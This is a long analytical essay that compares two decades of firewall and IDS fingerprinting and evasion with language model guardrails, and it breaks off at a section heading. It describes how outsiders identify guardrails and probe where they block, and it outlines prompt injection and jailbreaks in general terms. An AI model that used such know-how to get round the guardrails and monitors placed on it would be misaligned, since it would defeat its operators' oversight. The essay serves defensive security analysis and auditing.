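# What two decades of firewall fingerprinting and evasion predict for language model guardrails

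## What network firewalls, web filters and language model guardrails do

Since the 1990s, organisations have placed filters between their computers and the internet. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors copies of network traffic and raises an alarm on suspected attacks; an intrusion prevention system (IPS) also blocks them. A web application firewall (WAF) checks web requests before they reach an application and blocks those that look like attacks. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use similar filters. A guardrail is a component, separate from a language model's trained behaviour, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. A deployed model's guardrail stack is all the layers around it, such as input and output classifiers, monitoring and account enforcement.

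Over more than two decades, outsiders have learned to tell from a site's responses which firewall or web filter protects it (fingerprinting) and to get forbidden input past the filter unrecognised (evasion). Defenders have changed their products in response. The public record of that contest is long, while the record on guardrails covers only a few years. Whether the older record can predict anything about guardrails depends on how similarly the systems work, and the easiest way to compare them is to follow one request through all of them.

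### One request through three filters

Suppose a customer types a question into the chat box on a bank's website. The browser puts the text into a web request using HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. The network carries the request as a series of packets. Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds part of the request.

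The IDS sits beside this route. A network switch, or a tap on the cable, gives it a copy of each packet while the original travels on to the bank's server. Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an IDS placed this way a passive sensor.

*Snort* (Roesch, 1999) describes how a small free IDS of the same name processes the copy. A decoder first sorts the packet's bytes into protocol layers. A detection engine then compares the result with a list of rules. Each rule names addresses and ports and may add further tests, such as a string the payload must contain. A rule matches only if every test succeeds, and the first matching rule determines whether Snort ignores the packet, logs it, or logs it and alerts an administrator. Written patterns like these rules are called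 signatures.

The customer sees none of this. If the question had matched a signature, the bank's server would still have received it, and a staff member would have learned of it afterwards.

An IPS inspects traffic as an IDS does, but it sits inline, meaning that traffic has to pass through it. It can therefore end the connection, block the sender's address, or remove the malicious part of a message and forward the rest. When it stops traffic, the sender sees a connection break or a server that no longer answers. According to Scarfone and Mell, administrators can usually turn off the prevention features, which makes the IPS function as an IDS.

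The WAF works on whole web requests. ModSecurity, the best-documented open-source example, handles each exchange in five phases, according to Feisty Duck's *Introduction* to the *ModSecurity Handbook*. It checks the request's headers, and then its body once all of it has arrived. If no blocking rule matches, the application receives the request and produces a response, and ModSecurity checks the response's headers and then its body. The fifth phase only writes logs, since by then there is nothing left to block. To block reliably, the filter has to hold back complete requests and responses until it has checked them, which uses extra memory.

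A ModSecurity rule specifies where to look, how to look and what to do on a match. The handbook's first sample rule searches every parameter of a request for a fragment of script. On a match, it logs the problem, stops processing and returns error code 404, which normally means a page does not exist. The sender of a blocked request may therefore see what looks like a broken link.

Neither of these filters can distinguish a malicious question in English from an ordinary one. A jailbreak is an input strategy that makes a model give answers its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if they came from its user. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) points out that both arrive inside well-formed requests from normal addresses. The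 harm lies in what the words mean, so detecting it requires interpreting the text.

Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, sells a guardrail that does this in front of a customer's model. The guardrail must first find the prompt inside the request, because model providers put it in different fields. If it doesn't recognise the format, it analyses the entire request body. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), this can cause false alarms, for instance when a customer-name field beside the prompt triggers the detector for personal data.

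Several detectors then analyze the prompt in parallel. According to Radwan and Deschamps's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the detector for unsafe topics is Llama Guard 3, a language model tuned for content classification, which labels a prompt safe or unsafe and names one of 13 categories. Each analysis gets two seconds, after which the firewall proceeds with only the detections that have finished. The customer's rules then determine the action, such as logging the prompt, blocking it or sending back a prepared reply.

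If the prompt gets through, the model starts to answer, and a more complete set of guardrails checks the answer too. In the design that Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose, the filter checks the text as the model produces it and can mask a phone number, substitute a safe reply or cut the answer off. It then logs the decision and updates its history of the conversation, so that repeated attempts count together. The bank's customer might see a refusal, a canned message, an answer with a gap in it, or one that stops halfway. Someone who keeps trying might lose their account. A refusal alone is weak evidence about the guardrail, because models also learn to refuse during training.

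### Known bad, known good

All the filters on this route can work from a description of what to block. A signature describes one known attack, so it works very well against that attack and poorly against new ones. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature that looks for the file name of known malware and misses the same malware after a small change to the name. Llama Guard also works from a description of what to block, but a looser one, since it learned its categories in training and can apply them to sentences nobody has written before.

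The alternative is to define what is allowed and refuse everything else. Some intrusion detection systems (IDS) attempt a statistical version of this. They record normal activity for days or weeks and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. This can detect attacks that no signature covers, but it can also flag legitimate traffic, such as a maintenance team's monthly large file transfer that didn't occur during the recording period.

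Web applications allow stricter rules. ModSecurity, for example, can limit which request methods, headers and content types a site accepts. A banking application also has a defined set of operations, such as checking a balance or making a transfer, so its owner can list them all and permit only those, without having to anticipate every attack. Molteni uses this example in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* to explain why language models are harder to protect.

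A chat box has no such list. The bank can tell its guardrail to admit only questions about finance, but a classifier must then judge which questions are about finance, and it can block some that are and admit some that aren't. A strict list becomes possible again when a model acts as an agent, calling software tools to issue refunds or change accounts. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose giving each tool lists of permitted and forbidden calls and checking the format of what the model sends to it.

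A security system can be passive because of where it sits or how it is configured. An intrusion detection system (IDS) on a network tap is passive because it receives only a copy of the traffic. It can inject packets to try to disrupt a connection, but Scarfone and Mell rate this as generally less effective than blocking inline. A web application firewall (WAF) that sits inline can still be configured only to observe. ModSecurity's designer wanted operators to have that option, so it changes nothing unless a rule instructs it to. Cloudflare's prompt rules also let operators choose between logging and blocking. The fact that a guardrail exists, or that a vendor has sold one, is therefore not evidence that it blocks anything.

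### From Stalker to Llama Guard

Research on intrusion detection goes back to the 1980s. Pearson's *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter from 2000, dates the first commercial products, the Computer Misuse Detection System and Stalker, to 1992. Both analysed the logs of individual computers. It is uncertain which product came first. In July 2000, a contributor to a specialist mailing list who signed as mjr recalled another product on sale at about the same time, and doubted vendors' claims to have been first. Network intrusion detection products became popular in 1997, when Internet Security Systems released RealSecure and the equipment maker Cisco bought Wheelgroup, a firm founded by former Air Force researchers.

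Blocking came soon after. The founder of the company behind BlackICE left his previous employer in 1998 to build it. In Errata Security's *A bit of IDS history* (2012), he calls it the first intrusion prevention system (IPS). Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham published a paper on slipping attacks past network IDSs, also in 1998, so evasion research is about as old as the IPS. Snort came out in December of that year, and its author, Roesch, presented it at a conference the next year. Commercial systems then cost at least thousands of dollars, while Snort was free and about 100 kilobytes, and administrators could install it in minutes.

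Allen, Christie and colleagues (2000) were worried about the market for intrusion detection products. In *State of the Practice of Intrusion Detection Technologies*, a January 2000 study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, they reported that buyers were following their peers and paying little attention to what the products could do, and that management mainly wanted to be able to show it had taken due care if a case came to court.

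ModSecurity began in 2002 as a hobby, according to its creator, Ristic (2010), in *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)*. The first release came out that November, and in 2006 he sold the business to Breach Security. ModSecurity is only an engine and needs a set of rules. The most widely used set is the OWASP Core Rule Set (2018), which volunteers maintain under OWASP, a non-profit community for application security. The security company Trustwave bought Breach in 2010 and announced a more permissive licence for ModSecurity in 2011. Feisty Duck recounts that commercial WAF vendors then began to build the engine into their products, with the Core Rule Set as the default. Products sold under different names could thus contain the same engine and rules. Trustwave transferred ModSecurity to OWASP in January 2024.

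PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard for companies that handle payment card data, made WAFs close to compulsory for many businesses. From 30 June 2008, its requirement 6.6 obliged these companies either to have specialists review the code of their web applications or to install an application firewall in front of them. Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls*, expected most to choose the firewall, because code review is slow and expensive. This worried him even though he had built a WAF himself, and he thought companies should do both.

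Companies no longer have that choice. The PCI Security Standards Council's FAQ on superseded requirements confirms that after 31 March 2025 every public-facing web application in scope needs an automated tool that detects and prevents attacks. In the wording that the accounting firm BDO reproduces, the tool may raise an alert instead of blocking an attack, provided that someone investigates immediately. Companies can also rent the tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to meet the standard with its hosted WAF and a set of ready-made rules.

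Guardrail models are newer than network firewalls and web filters. OpenAI opened a moderation classifier to outside developers in 2022. In December 2023, Meta published Llama Guard, which labels both prompts and responses. In 2024, Microsoft added Prompt Shields, a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection, to its Azure cloud, and Google released its ShieldGemma classifiers. In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which check its models' inputs and outputs.

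These five filters differ in who operates them. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers around models they host, and Microsoft rents its detector to cloud customers. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloads that take effect only after somebody connects them to an application and writes a rule for handling what they flag.

### Web firewall vendors turn to prompts

WAFs and guardrails are alike partly because some guardrails were built as extensions of WAFs. Molteni introduced Firewall for AI as a WAF for applications that use language models, and planned for it to score every prompt from 1 to 99, with 1 meaning most likely to be an injection. Customers would write WAF rules that combined this score with older signals, such as the likelihood that a request came from a bot. The product, now sold as AI Security for Apps, became generally available on 11 March 2026. Its detections still feed the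 rules engine that customers use for the rest of their web security.

TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer* names Akamai, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point among the other established firms that have made the same move, alongside a growing number of specialists. The market is so new that estimates of its size range from $30 million to $260 million a year.

In January 2026 Vendrell Farreny and colleagues turned the resemblance into a design. Their Generative Application Firewall would be a single point through which all traffic to and from a language model application passes, and it would coordinate the prompt filters, data masking and guardrails that companies now install piecemeal. The model for this is explicitly the WAF. The design has five layers:

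- The network layer limits the rate of requests and blocks abusive addresses.
- The access layer checks who the user is and which tools that user may employ.
- The syntactic layer inspects format and encoding.
- The semantic layer looks for prompts that are harmful when read alone.
- The context layer looks for attacks that build up over several turns, and may need a second language model to do so.

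The paper lists the attacks each layer should catch. Conventional web attacks appear alongside new ones in the first three layers but not in the last two, which suggests that what guardrails inherit from earlier firewalls ends at the third layer.

The paper's authors all work for NeuralTrust, a vendor in this market, and the paper proposes an architecture without testing one. It defines the delay such a firewall would add as the difference between the 95th-percentile response times with and without it, but reports no measurements. It also overstates some of the differences from WAFs. It argues that WAFs evaluate each request in isolation and can only allow or block it, but ModSecurity has persistent storage for tracking users and events over time, and Scarfone and Mell had already described intrusion prevention systems that rewrite traffic in 2007. The analyst Rik Turner told TechTarget that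 many current LLM firewalls themselves analyse prompts one at a time and may miss an attack that spreads over a conversation.

The proposal departs from older practice on two more important points. ModSecurity deliberately offers no way to clean up a suspicious request. Its designer argued that anyone sure enough of an attack to edit the request should block it instead, since editing lets the attacker try to defeat the edits with nothing to lose. The generative firewall would edit freely, though much of what it edits is the model's own output, where this objection is weaker. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues also want the filter to fall back on conservative policies when its detectors have trouble, and they advise against letting it fail open, which means letting traffic through uninspected when the filter breaks or is overloaded. Cloudflare's two-second limit is closer to failing open, at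 least for a detector that doesn't finish in time.

### When a past pattern should recur

A past pattern in network and web filters should recur in language model guardrails where its cause is also present. This is a better basis for prediction than shared vendors and vocabulary, because a company can sell two filters from one dashboard even if they fail for unrelated reasons. The test requires working out why the pattern arose in network and web filters, then looking for public evidence that the same condition holds around language models. Each section from here to the conclusion ends with this test and a verdict that the pattern recurs, recurs in altered form, or does not recur.

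Permitting only known good requests worked for web applications because a site such as a bank's performs a limited number of operations, which its owner could list. Chat requests cannot be listed this way because customers can type anything. The tools behind the model, however, accept limited inputs. A refund function, for example, takes an order number and an amount, and a filter can hold both to fixed limits. This suggests that the practice carries over to language models in altered form, as a control on what the model may do.

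## How outsiders identify which filter is in place

Anyone who can send a request to a website can study the response, and fingerprinting uses the differences between products' responses to tell them apart. The practice began with operating systems and web servers, about ten years before anyone released a tool for web application firewalls (WAFs). By then, most of the later arguments about hiding a product's identity were already under way.

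### From greetings to behaviour

In the 1990s an outsider could often identify a machine's operating system by reading its banner, a line of text that many machines sent to each new connection, giving the system's name and version. Web servers put similar information in a header called Server. Fyodor (1998), in *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting*, complained that vendors still shipped systems with these banners and that many administrators left them on. But banners were becoming less useful for identification, because more people were turning them off and anyone could put false text in them.

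Fyodor, the pseudonymous creator of the free network scanner Nmap, identified operating systems by their behaviour instead. TCP/IP, the set of rules computers use to exchange packets on the internet, leaves some cases open, and programmers get others wrong, so two operating systems can react differently to the same unusual packet. One such difference separates only broad families of systems, but many differences together, compared with a file of known results, could tell neighbouring versions of Linux apart. Fyodor tried Nmap on well-known sites in October 1998. Many of their owners had removed the banners that revealed their operating systems, but Nmap still identified the systems.

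Fingerprinting identifies an implementation, so products that share code look alike. One fingerprinting tool could not distinguish Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows NT, apparently because Microsoft had used the same network code in all three. This limit matters for WAFs because several vendors' products contain the ModSecurity engine.

*Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Smart, Malan and Jahanian, 2000) reported over 450 entries in Nmap's file of known results. Nmap's *OS Detection* page now gives the number as more than 2,600.

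Lee, Rowe and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting and Defending against Web-Server Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to web servers. The HTTP standard grades its requirements with the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY, and a server can work acceptably while ignoring some of them. Lee and colleagues sorted the resulting differences into three kinds:

- Lexical differences are in the wording. For a missing page, the Apache server returned "Not Found" and Microsoft's returned "Object Not Found".
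- Syntactic differences are in the order of elements, such as whether the date comes before or after the server's name.
- Semantic differences are in how a server interprets a request that has several possible readings.

HMAP, the tool built by Lee and colleagues, ran a series of tests and counted, for each server in its collection, how many answers matched, how many did not, and how many it could not compare. An informal survey of the 100 most visited websites found that about 5% omitted the Server header or left it blank. Lee and colleagues thought that hiding the header this way would work only against "an uninformed attacker". *Fingerprinting web servers through Transformer-encoded HTTP response headers* (2024), which uses a neural network for the same task, still cites their work to show that hiding the header is insufficient.

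### Naming the firewall

In May 2009 Wendel Henrique and Sandro Gauci presented wafw00f, a tool for fingerprinting web application firewalls, at an OWASP conference in Kraków. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack Web Application Firewalls* (2009), it detected more than 20 products. Henrique said the products could be identified by their many distinctive behaviours, contrary to vendors' claims that their filters worked in stealth.

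According to Enable Security's *WAFW00F* page, the tool first sends a normal request, and for some products the reply is enough to identify them. If it isn't, wafw00f sends requests that may look malicious and tries to identify the product from the response. If that also fails, it uses the replies it has collected to guess whether any filter is responding at all, which is a weaker result because it doesn't identify the product.

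The current version lists about 170 products, including some that are not firewalls, such as load balancers, content delivery networks and a website builder. Finding one of these in front of a site does not prove that a WAF is switched on.

Ryan Barnett, who wrote rules for ModSecurity, ran the detection tool wafw00f against his own installation and read the tool's source code. *WAF Detection with wafw00f* (Barnett, 2009) lists several things that can give away a web application firewall (WAF), including cookies that it adds to the traffic, altered headers, unusual error codes and abruptly closed connections. To detect ModSecurity, wafw00f relied on the error code that the Core Rule Set returned by default when it blocked a request. An administrator could change that code with a small edit to the configuration, so the tool could recognise only installations that kept the default code.

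Barnett compared this to a badly written filter rule that matches an incidental detail of an attack. A fingerprint is a signature for a filter, and it breaks for the same reason that attack signatures do.

A later tool, Miroslav Stampar's identYwaf, depends less on incidental details. Kali Tools' *identYwaf* page calls the method "blind inference" and says it covers more than 80 products. The tool sends a fixed set of requests that resemble attacks but do no damage, and infers the product from which ones the filter blocks. This works because, as Barnett noted, each WAF comes with its own built-in rules. Each request is either blocked or let through, so a set of *n* requests has up to 2<sup>n</sup> possible outcomes, and even a small set can distinguish many products if their rules differ enough.

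A custom error page does little to hinder this method, because the user can tell the tool which error code or text marks a rejection on a given site. The tool then works from the pattern of rejections, which the operator can change only by changing what the filter blocks. Many operators do adjust their rules, which makes the result less reliable, but few would do so only to avoid recognition, because the rules are there to stop attacks.

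### What the name is worth

Fyodor explained why attackers want this information. Some weaknesses allow only one attempt, because a failed attempt crashes the program, so it helps to know the system beforehand. Worse, in his view, someone could scan 500,000 machines in advance, keep the results, and only have to search them for vulnerable machines when a new weakness became public. He also described a confidence trick in which a caller poses as support staff from a company whose equipment the scan has found.

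With WAFs the benefit is less direct, since the target is usually the application behind the filter. Barnett thought that knowing the product helped an attacker refine a strategy. Henrique went further and said that knowing both the product and its version made a WAF easy to exploit. Imperva, a WAF vendor, objected that presenting detection as a major risk was biased. In Security Boulevard's *WAF research media coverage and a response to Imperva* (2009), Gauci largely agreed, describing detection as another step in an attacker's reconnaissance rather than a major security issue in itself.

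Many attackers skip identification. On the mailing list for the HTTP standard, Erenkrantz (2007) wrote that the attackers he saw tried every exploit, whatever the server reported about itself. Nmap's *Clever Trickery* page likewise reports that its author's Apache server received daily attacks that could work only on Microsoft's server. Neither source gives counts, but Nmap is a reconnaissance tool, so its author had no reason to play down reconnaissance. Identification seems to have mattered mainly to attackers who had picked a particular target and were willing to spend time on it.

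Defenders use the same tools. Smart and colleagues, who were trying to stop fingerprinting, agreed that administrators should be able to fingerprint their own machines to find known vulnerabilities. Nmap's *Remote OS Detection* chapter lists this first among the reasons to use the feature. A company with hundreds of websites can also use a WAF fingerprinter to help record which filter protects each site.

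Fingerprinting can also serve as a rough audit. In Barnett's test, wafw00f recognised ModSecurity only while the engine was set to enforce its rules. If the tool no longer finds a filter it found last month, the filter may have been left in observation mode. Someone may also have changed the error code, so the owner still has to check which happened.

### Labels and behaviour

The easiest way to hide a filter or server is to change what it reports about itself. Administrators removed banners, altered error codes and used the same block page for everything. Barnett half-jokingly suggested changing ModSecurity's Server header to impersonate a competitor's WAF. These measures defeat tools that look for the default label, but they don't change how the filter or server behaves, so they only delay an outsider who tests its behaviour.

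Smart and colleagues built a "fingerprint scrubber" that sat between a network and the internet and rewrote packets so that replies from different makes of machine looked alike. For example, it put optional fields into a fixed order and cut error messages to a standard length. It blocked the fingerprinting scans known at the time and forwarded traffic as fast as an ordinary machine.

The scrubber left two gaps. Operating systems take different amounts of time to recover from a lost packet, and adding random delays would have slowed the network without reliably hiding the differences. The scrubber also ignored the application level, so a banner sent by a mail program passed through unchanged. One of the scrubber's changes could interfere with how computers find out how large a packet the route can carry, so Smart and colleagues made that change optional.

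Pretending to be another system was riskier. According to the Nmap page, imitating a device with weak security may mean copying the weakness, such as connection numbers that an attacker can predict. The disguise may also be implausible. One demonstration disguised a Linux computer as a Sega Dreamcast games console, but the computer was also running a mail server. Deception software can also have its own security flaws. A friend of Nmap's author installed a program that imitated an infected machine to fool attackers, and one of them broke in through a flaw in that program.

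The page describes all this as "mostly security by obscurity", useful at best to people who have already fixed their vulnerabilities. It also covers Cisco Security Agent, a commercial product whose maker promised that Nmap would not identify protected machines. Nmap's author was investigating whether the scanner could detect the product and adjust for it.

Of these responses, only the scrubber made identification harder for someone who knew what to look for, and timing still provided a clue. Changing labels only delayed identification. None of the responses removed the vulnerability that an attacker hoped to exploit after identifying the system.

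### Secret rules

Vendors of commercial IDSs hid their signatures as well as their products' names. They did this partly because signatures take time and expertise to write, and a competitor could copy them. They also claimed that secrecy made their products harder to evade.

*Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, 2005) tested that claim by comparing Snort, whose rules anyone can read, with RealSecure, which was commonly considered the most widely deployed commercial IDS.

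Their account of what secrecy protects is easiest to state with sets. Let *A* be all the traffic that successfully carries out a given attack, and *S* all the traffic that matches the signature for it. A perfect signature would make *A* and *S* identical. In practice they overlap only in part:

- Traffic in *A* but outside *S* is an evasion. The attack succeeds and no alarm follows.
- Traffic in *S* but outside *A* is a false alarm. Somebody who can produce it at will can flood the staff with alerts until they stop paying attention.

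Keeping the signature secret is supposed to stop outsiders from learning where the edge of *S* lies. An outsider without a copy of the product has to keep changing an attack and checking whether it raises an alarm. This can take a long time, since the outsider has little indication of which changes are worth trying.

Mutz and colleagues downloaded an evaluation version of RealSecure from the vendor's website and recorded every instruction the program executed while it inspected test traffic. The vendor had written the checks into the program itself, not into the separate signature file the researchers had hoped to find. The record for a single empty packet ran to several million lines, but the vendor had made no obvious attempt to disguise the code, and the researchers could locate the checks behind a given alarm.

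The main test used one known attack on the Apache web server. The researchers produced a version that Snort missed, but RealSecure still raised all three of its alerts. They did not find a version that RealSecure also missed until they had studied the recorded instructions.

RealSecure, the closed product, had the better signature for this attack. It checked the condition that made the attack work, while Snort's two written rules looked for strings from particular published exploits. Another RealSecure signature was crude and flagged any sufficiently long packet addressed to a computer's time service, whatever the packet contained. Keeping the signatures secret from attackers also hid them from customers, who had no easy way to tell the good rule from the bad one. In earlier work, the same group had found vendors unwilling to share signatures even in return for feedback on how well the signatures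 detected attacks.

Mutz and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "security through obscurity does not work", but in the body of the paper they write that secret signatures give "only limited protection", which fits the evidence better. They studied one commercial product and one main attack, and they relied on having a copy of the product. They note that someone testing from outside might have wasted considerable effort disguising a part of the attack that the relevant signature never checked. Secrecy therefore did slow down outsiders who had no copy, but it was weak because the vendor gave copies away.

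### What guardrail operators make public

Laboratory studies from 2025 identified or approximated guardrails from the outside. But an outsider can often learn a good deal about a guardrail by reading.

Cloudflare names the model behind its unsafe-topic detector, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described their classifiers. But a bank that rents a guardrail need not tell its customers which one it uses, and they may see only a refusal that the bank wrote itself. Even so, the likely candidates are publicly known, as is much of what each is meant to detect.

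Outsiders can study Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma much as they could study RealSecure's evaluation copy, but with less work. Anyone can download either model and see how it classifies a piece of text. Its behavior is encoded in numerical weights rather than written rules, so an outsider learns about it by observing its outputs. The operator can still keep secret whether the bank uses the model, how sensitive it is, whether it has been retrained, and which other layers surround it.

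Outsiders have no copy of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to examine, so they can test them only through the service, where the provider can log the attempts, link them to an account and close that account. The provider can also replace a classifier without shipping anything to customers. Testing through the service is much closer to the slow method that Mutz and colleagues were able to avoid, and secrecy should help the provider more than it helped the makers of RealSecure.

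Hiding which guardrail is in use conflicts with the demand that AI developers be open about safety. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they intend to apply, and some also publish test results for the safeguards. Without this information, customers, researchers and governments have to take a guardrail on trust, but publishing it saves attackers some effort.

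The IDS case suggests that disclosure conflicts with security less than it seems to, because some details help an attacker much more than others. RealSecure came with a public list of its signatures' names and purposes. The description alone was enough to evade one of the minor alerts, but the researchers needed the exact checks to evade the others. The equivalent for a guardrail would be its weights, thresholds or training examples. A framework can state which harms the guardrail covers, who tested it and how often it failed without revealing any of these. A vague framework adds little protection and can hide a crude safeguard from the people relying on it.

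### Fingerprinting a model to audit the seller

Fingerprinting is useful to more than attackers. Administrators use Nmap to check their own networks, and customers similarly want to identify the language model they are being sold, though the seller may want to prevent it.

Some operators conceal which model they use, perhaps to switch models freely or to reduce their exposure to attacks tailored to a known model. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, doubt that concealment reduces this exposure, because an attacker who infers the model's identity can tailor the attack anyway. Their method identified the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time and included it in its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. They also propose using the method to check licences, for instance when a service runs on a model whose licence forbids commercial use.

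Another reason to check is fraud by relays, companies that resell access to models that other companies run. A relay can charge for an expensive model while sending requests to a cheap one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed an audit to catch this using facts near the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones may change from one attempt to the next. The audit uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. In tests on four models, each repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

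The audit has to allow for the genuine model's own inconsistency. The auditor therefore questions it a second time and calculates *p*<sub>0</sub>, an upper bound on how often it departs from its recorded answers, at 99% confidence. The relay then gets the same questions. If *k* of its *n* usable answers disagree with the record, the audit computes

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p<sub>0</sub>),

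the probability that an honest relay at the upper bound would produce at least that many disagreements. Below 5%, the audit reports a different model. If *n* is 100 and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, for example, a relay with 15 disagreements passes and a relay with 16 fails.

Across 16 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model), the audit caught all 155 substitutions that a seller would have a financial or practical reason to make. It wrongly flagged none of 16 honest controls, but with so few controls, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 17% at 95% confidence. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms did not match the advertised model. Fang and colleagues treat these mismatches as grounds for further investigation, and a statistical mismatch alone cannot support a stronger conclusion.

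These papers disagree mainly about the risk of false accusations. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that existing audits record the genuine model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings can appear to be cheating. Fang and colleagues had already tested five models in six configurations, catching 60 substitutions and raising no false alarms in 30 honest trials. Their results answer part of the objection, but a provider can use many more than six configurations.

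*AgentProv* (2026) argues that written answers are increasingly unreliable for auditing models that work as agents, and instead compares models by which software tools they choose when several would do the same job. The method detected when one model was substituted for the other in all 630 pairs tested. *CertClaim* replies that the system prompt, a provider's standing instructions to the model, may also change those choices.

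*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for occasional model substitution by finding individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings. Changes to those settings tend to shift a whole batch of answers together. The paper checks the test's error rate on 26 endpoints known to serve the model they advertise.

None of these audits is designed to identify a guardrail, but Li and colleagues note that a guardrail can alter the replies a fingerprint depends on or replace them with refusals. Fang and colleagues say that their method fingerprints the endpoint as served, not the model's weights alone. Outsiders see only the combined output of the model and guardrail, so they might mistake a stricter guardrail for a different model, or a model that has learned to refuse more often for a new guardrail.

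Concealment also hinders auditors. A relay that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Fang and colleagues counter this with ordinary-looking questions that the auditor can regenerate, but they offer no guarantee against a relay that recognises every test. Similarly, hiding a guardrail from attackers could stop a customer from checking that the guardrail it pays for is running.

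### Why fingerprinting should recur in altered form

The laboratory studies and audits show what outsiders can do, but not whether real attackers identify a guardrail before trying to get past it. To establish that, researchers would need to find attackers identifying the guardrail first in records of what they send, such as the prompts analysed by Cisco Talos, a security research group. Attackers may skip this step. Many who attacked web servers sent exploits to the wrong kind of server because trying an exploit took less effort than finding out which kind it was, and someone facing a chat box can also try a jailbreak without knowing what filter is behind it.

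Firewall fingerprinting arose because firewalls from different developers handled the same input differently and anyone could observe the result. Both conditions hold for guardrails. No standard defines exactly where a harmful request begins, so classifiers with different training will disagree about some prompts, and users can see which prompts get an answer. The evidence is less clear than with a WAF because the model's own refusals are mixed with the guardrail's.

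As with firewalls, hiding a guardrail's name or rewording its refusals should only delay identification, and in many cases the operator or vendor has already published the name. The details of the classifier itself should stay secret longer than RealSecure's did if the provider hosts it and releases no copy. Operators who use an unmodified Llama Guard don't have this protection, because Meta has released the model's weights.

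## Why network filters misread the traffic they inspect

An attacker can try to get past a filter by disguising the attack, or by leaving it unchanged and causing the filter to misread it. The second approach depends on a parsing discrepancy, a difference between how the filter and the protected system read the same input. Researchers described the problem in network intrusion detection systems in 1998, and it reappeared in web application firewalls after the network products had partly dealt with it.

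### What a passive observer cannot know

Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that every network intrusion detection system (IDS) then available had the same basic flaw. An IDS is supposed to detect attacks on computers, but it inspects only copies of packets. A packet's effect depends on how the receiving computer handles it, so the IDS has to predict that computer's behaviour, and the packets don't contain enough information to do this reliably.

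Some of the missing information concerns the network. Every packet carries a counter, called its time to live, that limits how many routers can forward it. An IDS at the edge of a large network may inspect a packet whose counter runs out before the packet reaches the server. Unless the IDS has a count of the routers in between, it can't determine whether the packet arrived.

An intrusion detection system (IDS) can also misread traffic because it cannot always determine which packets the receiving computer will accept. Operating systems differ in which damaged or unusual packets they accept, and an owner can change some of these settings. Even an IDS with a list of every computer's operating system could be wrong, because a computer that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept.

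Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous when an intrusion detection system (IDS) cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine ambiguities but don't consider the list exhaustive. Two depend on the layout of the network, one on the receiving computer's configuration and six on its operating system.

### ATXTACK and ATTCK

The paper gives a schematic example of how an attacker can use these gaps. An IDS has a signature for the word ATTACK, and the sender puts each letter in a separate packet.

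In an insertion attack, the sender adds a packet that the intrusion detection system (IDS) accepts but the target rejects. If that packet adds an X to the string ATTACK, the target still assembles ATTACK, but the IDS assembles ATXTACK, which doesn't match the signature for ATTACK.

In an evasion, the IDS rejects a packet that the target accepts. If that packet contains the second A, the target again assembles ATTACK while the IDS is left with ATTCK. (In its now usual, broader sense, "evasion" includes insertion.)

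An intrusion detection system (IDS) is open to insertion if it accepts packets that the target rejects, and to evasion if it rejects packets that the target accepts. Making it stricter therefore helps only until it is as strict as the target, and most networks contain many targets that differ in what they accept.

A router can split a large packet into fragments, which the receiving computer puts back together. Sometimes two fragments overlap and contain different data for the same position, and operating systems differ in which data they keep. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several versions of Unix replaced it in some cases. An intrusion detection system that applies one rule to all of them will therefore reassemble some packets differently from the computers that receive them.

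They then tested four popular products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, a monitoring engine that customers could program to work as an IDS. All four recognised a well-known attack on web servers when it arrived normally. The researchers built 27 tests around this attack, varying how the packets carried it. They used a real computer as the target so that they could compare what it received with what each IDS reported.

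None of the products recognised the attack when it arrived in fragments, although fragmentation is normal on the internet. NFR could reassemble fragments but did not find the signature in the reassembled traffic. SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four and correctly ignored malformed packets that RealSecure and NFR accepted, but it still lost track of some connections that the target handled correctly.

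The results don't rank the products, because one bug could cause many failures and the researchers had only limited access to NetRanger. Many of the faults were ordinary mistakes that a vendor could easily fix, such as not verifying a checksum (a number that reveals whether a packet is damaged). The ambiguities were more serious because even a perfectly written passive intrusion detection system would still face them.

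### Why a passive system fails open

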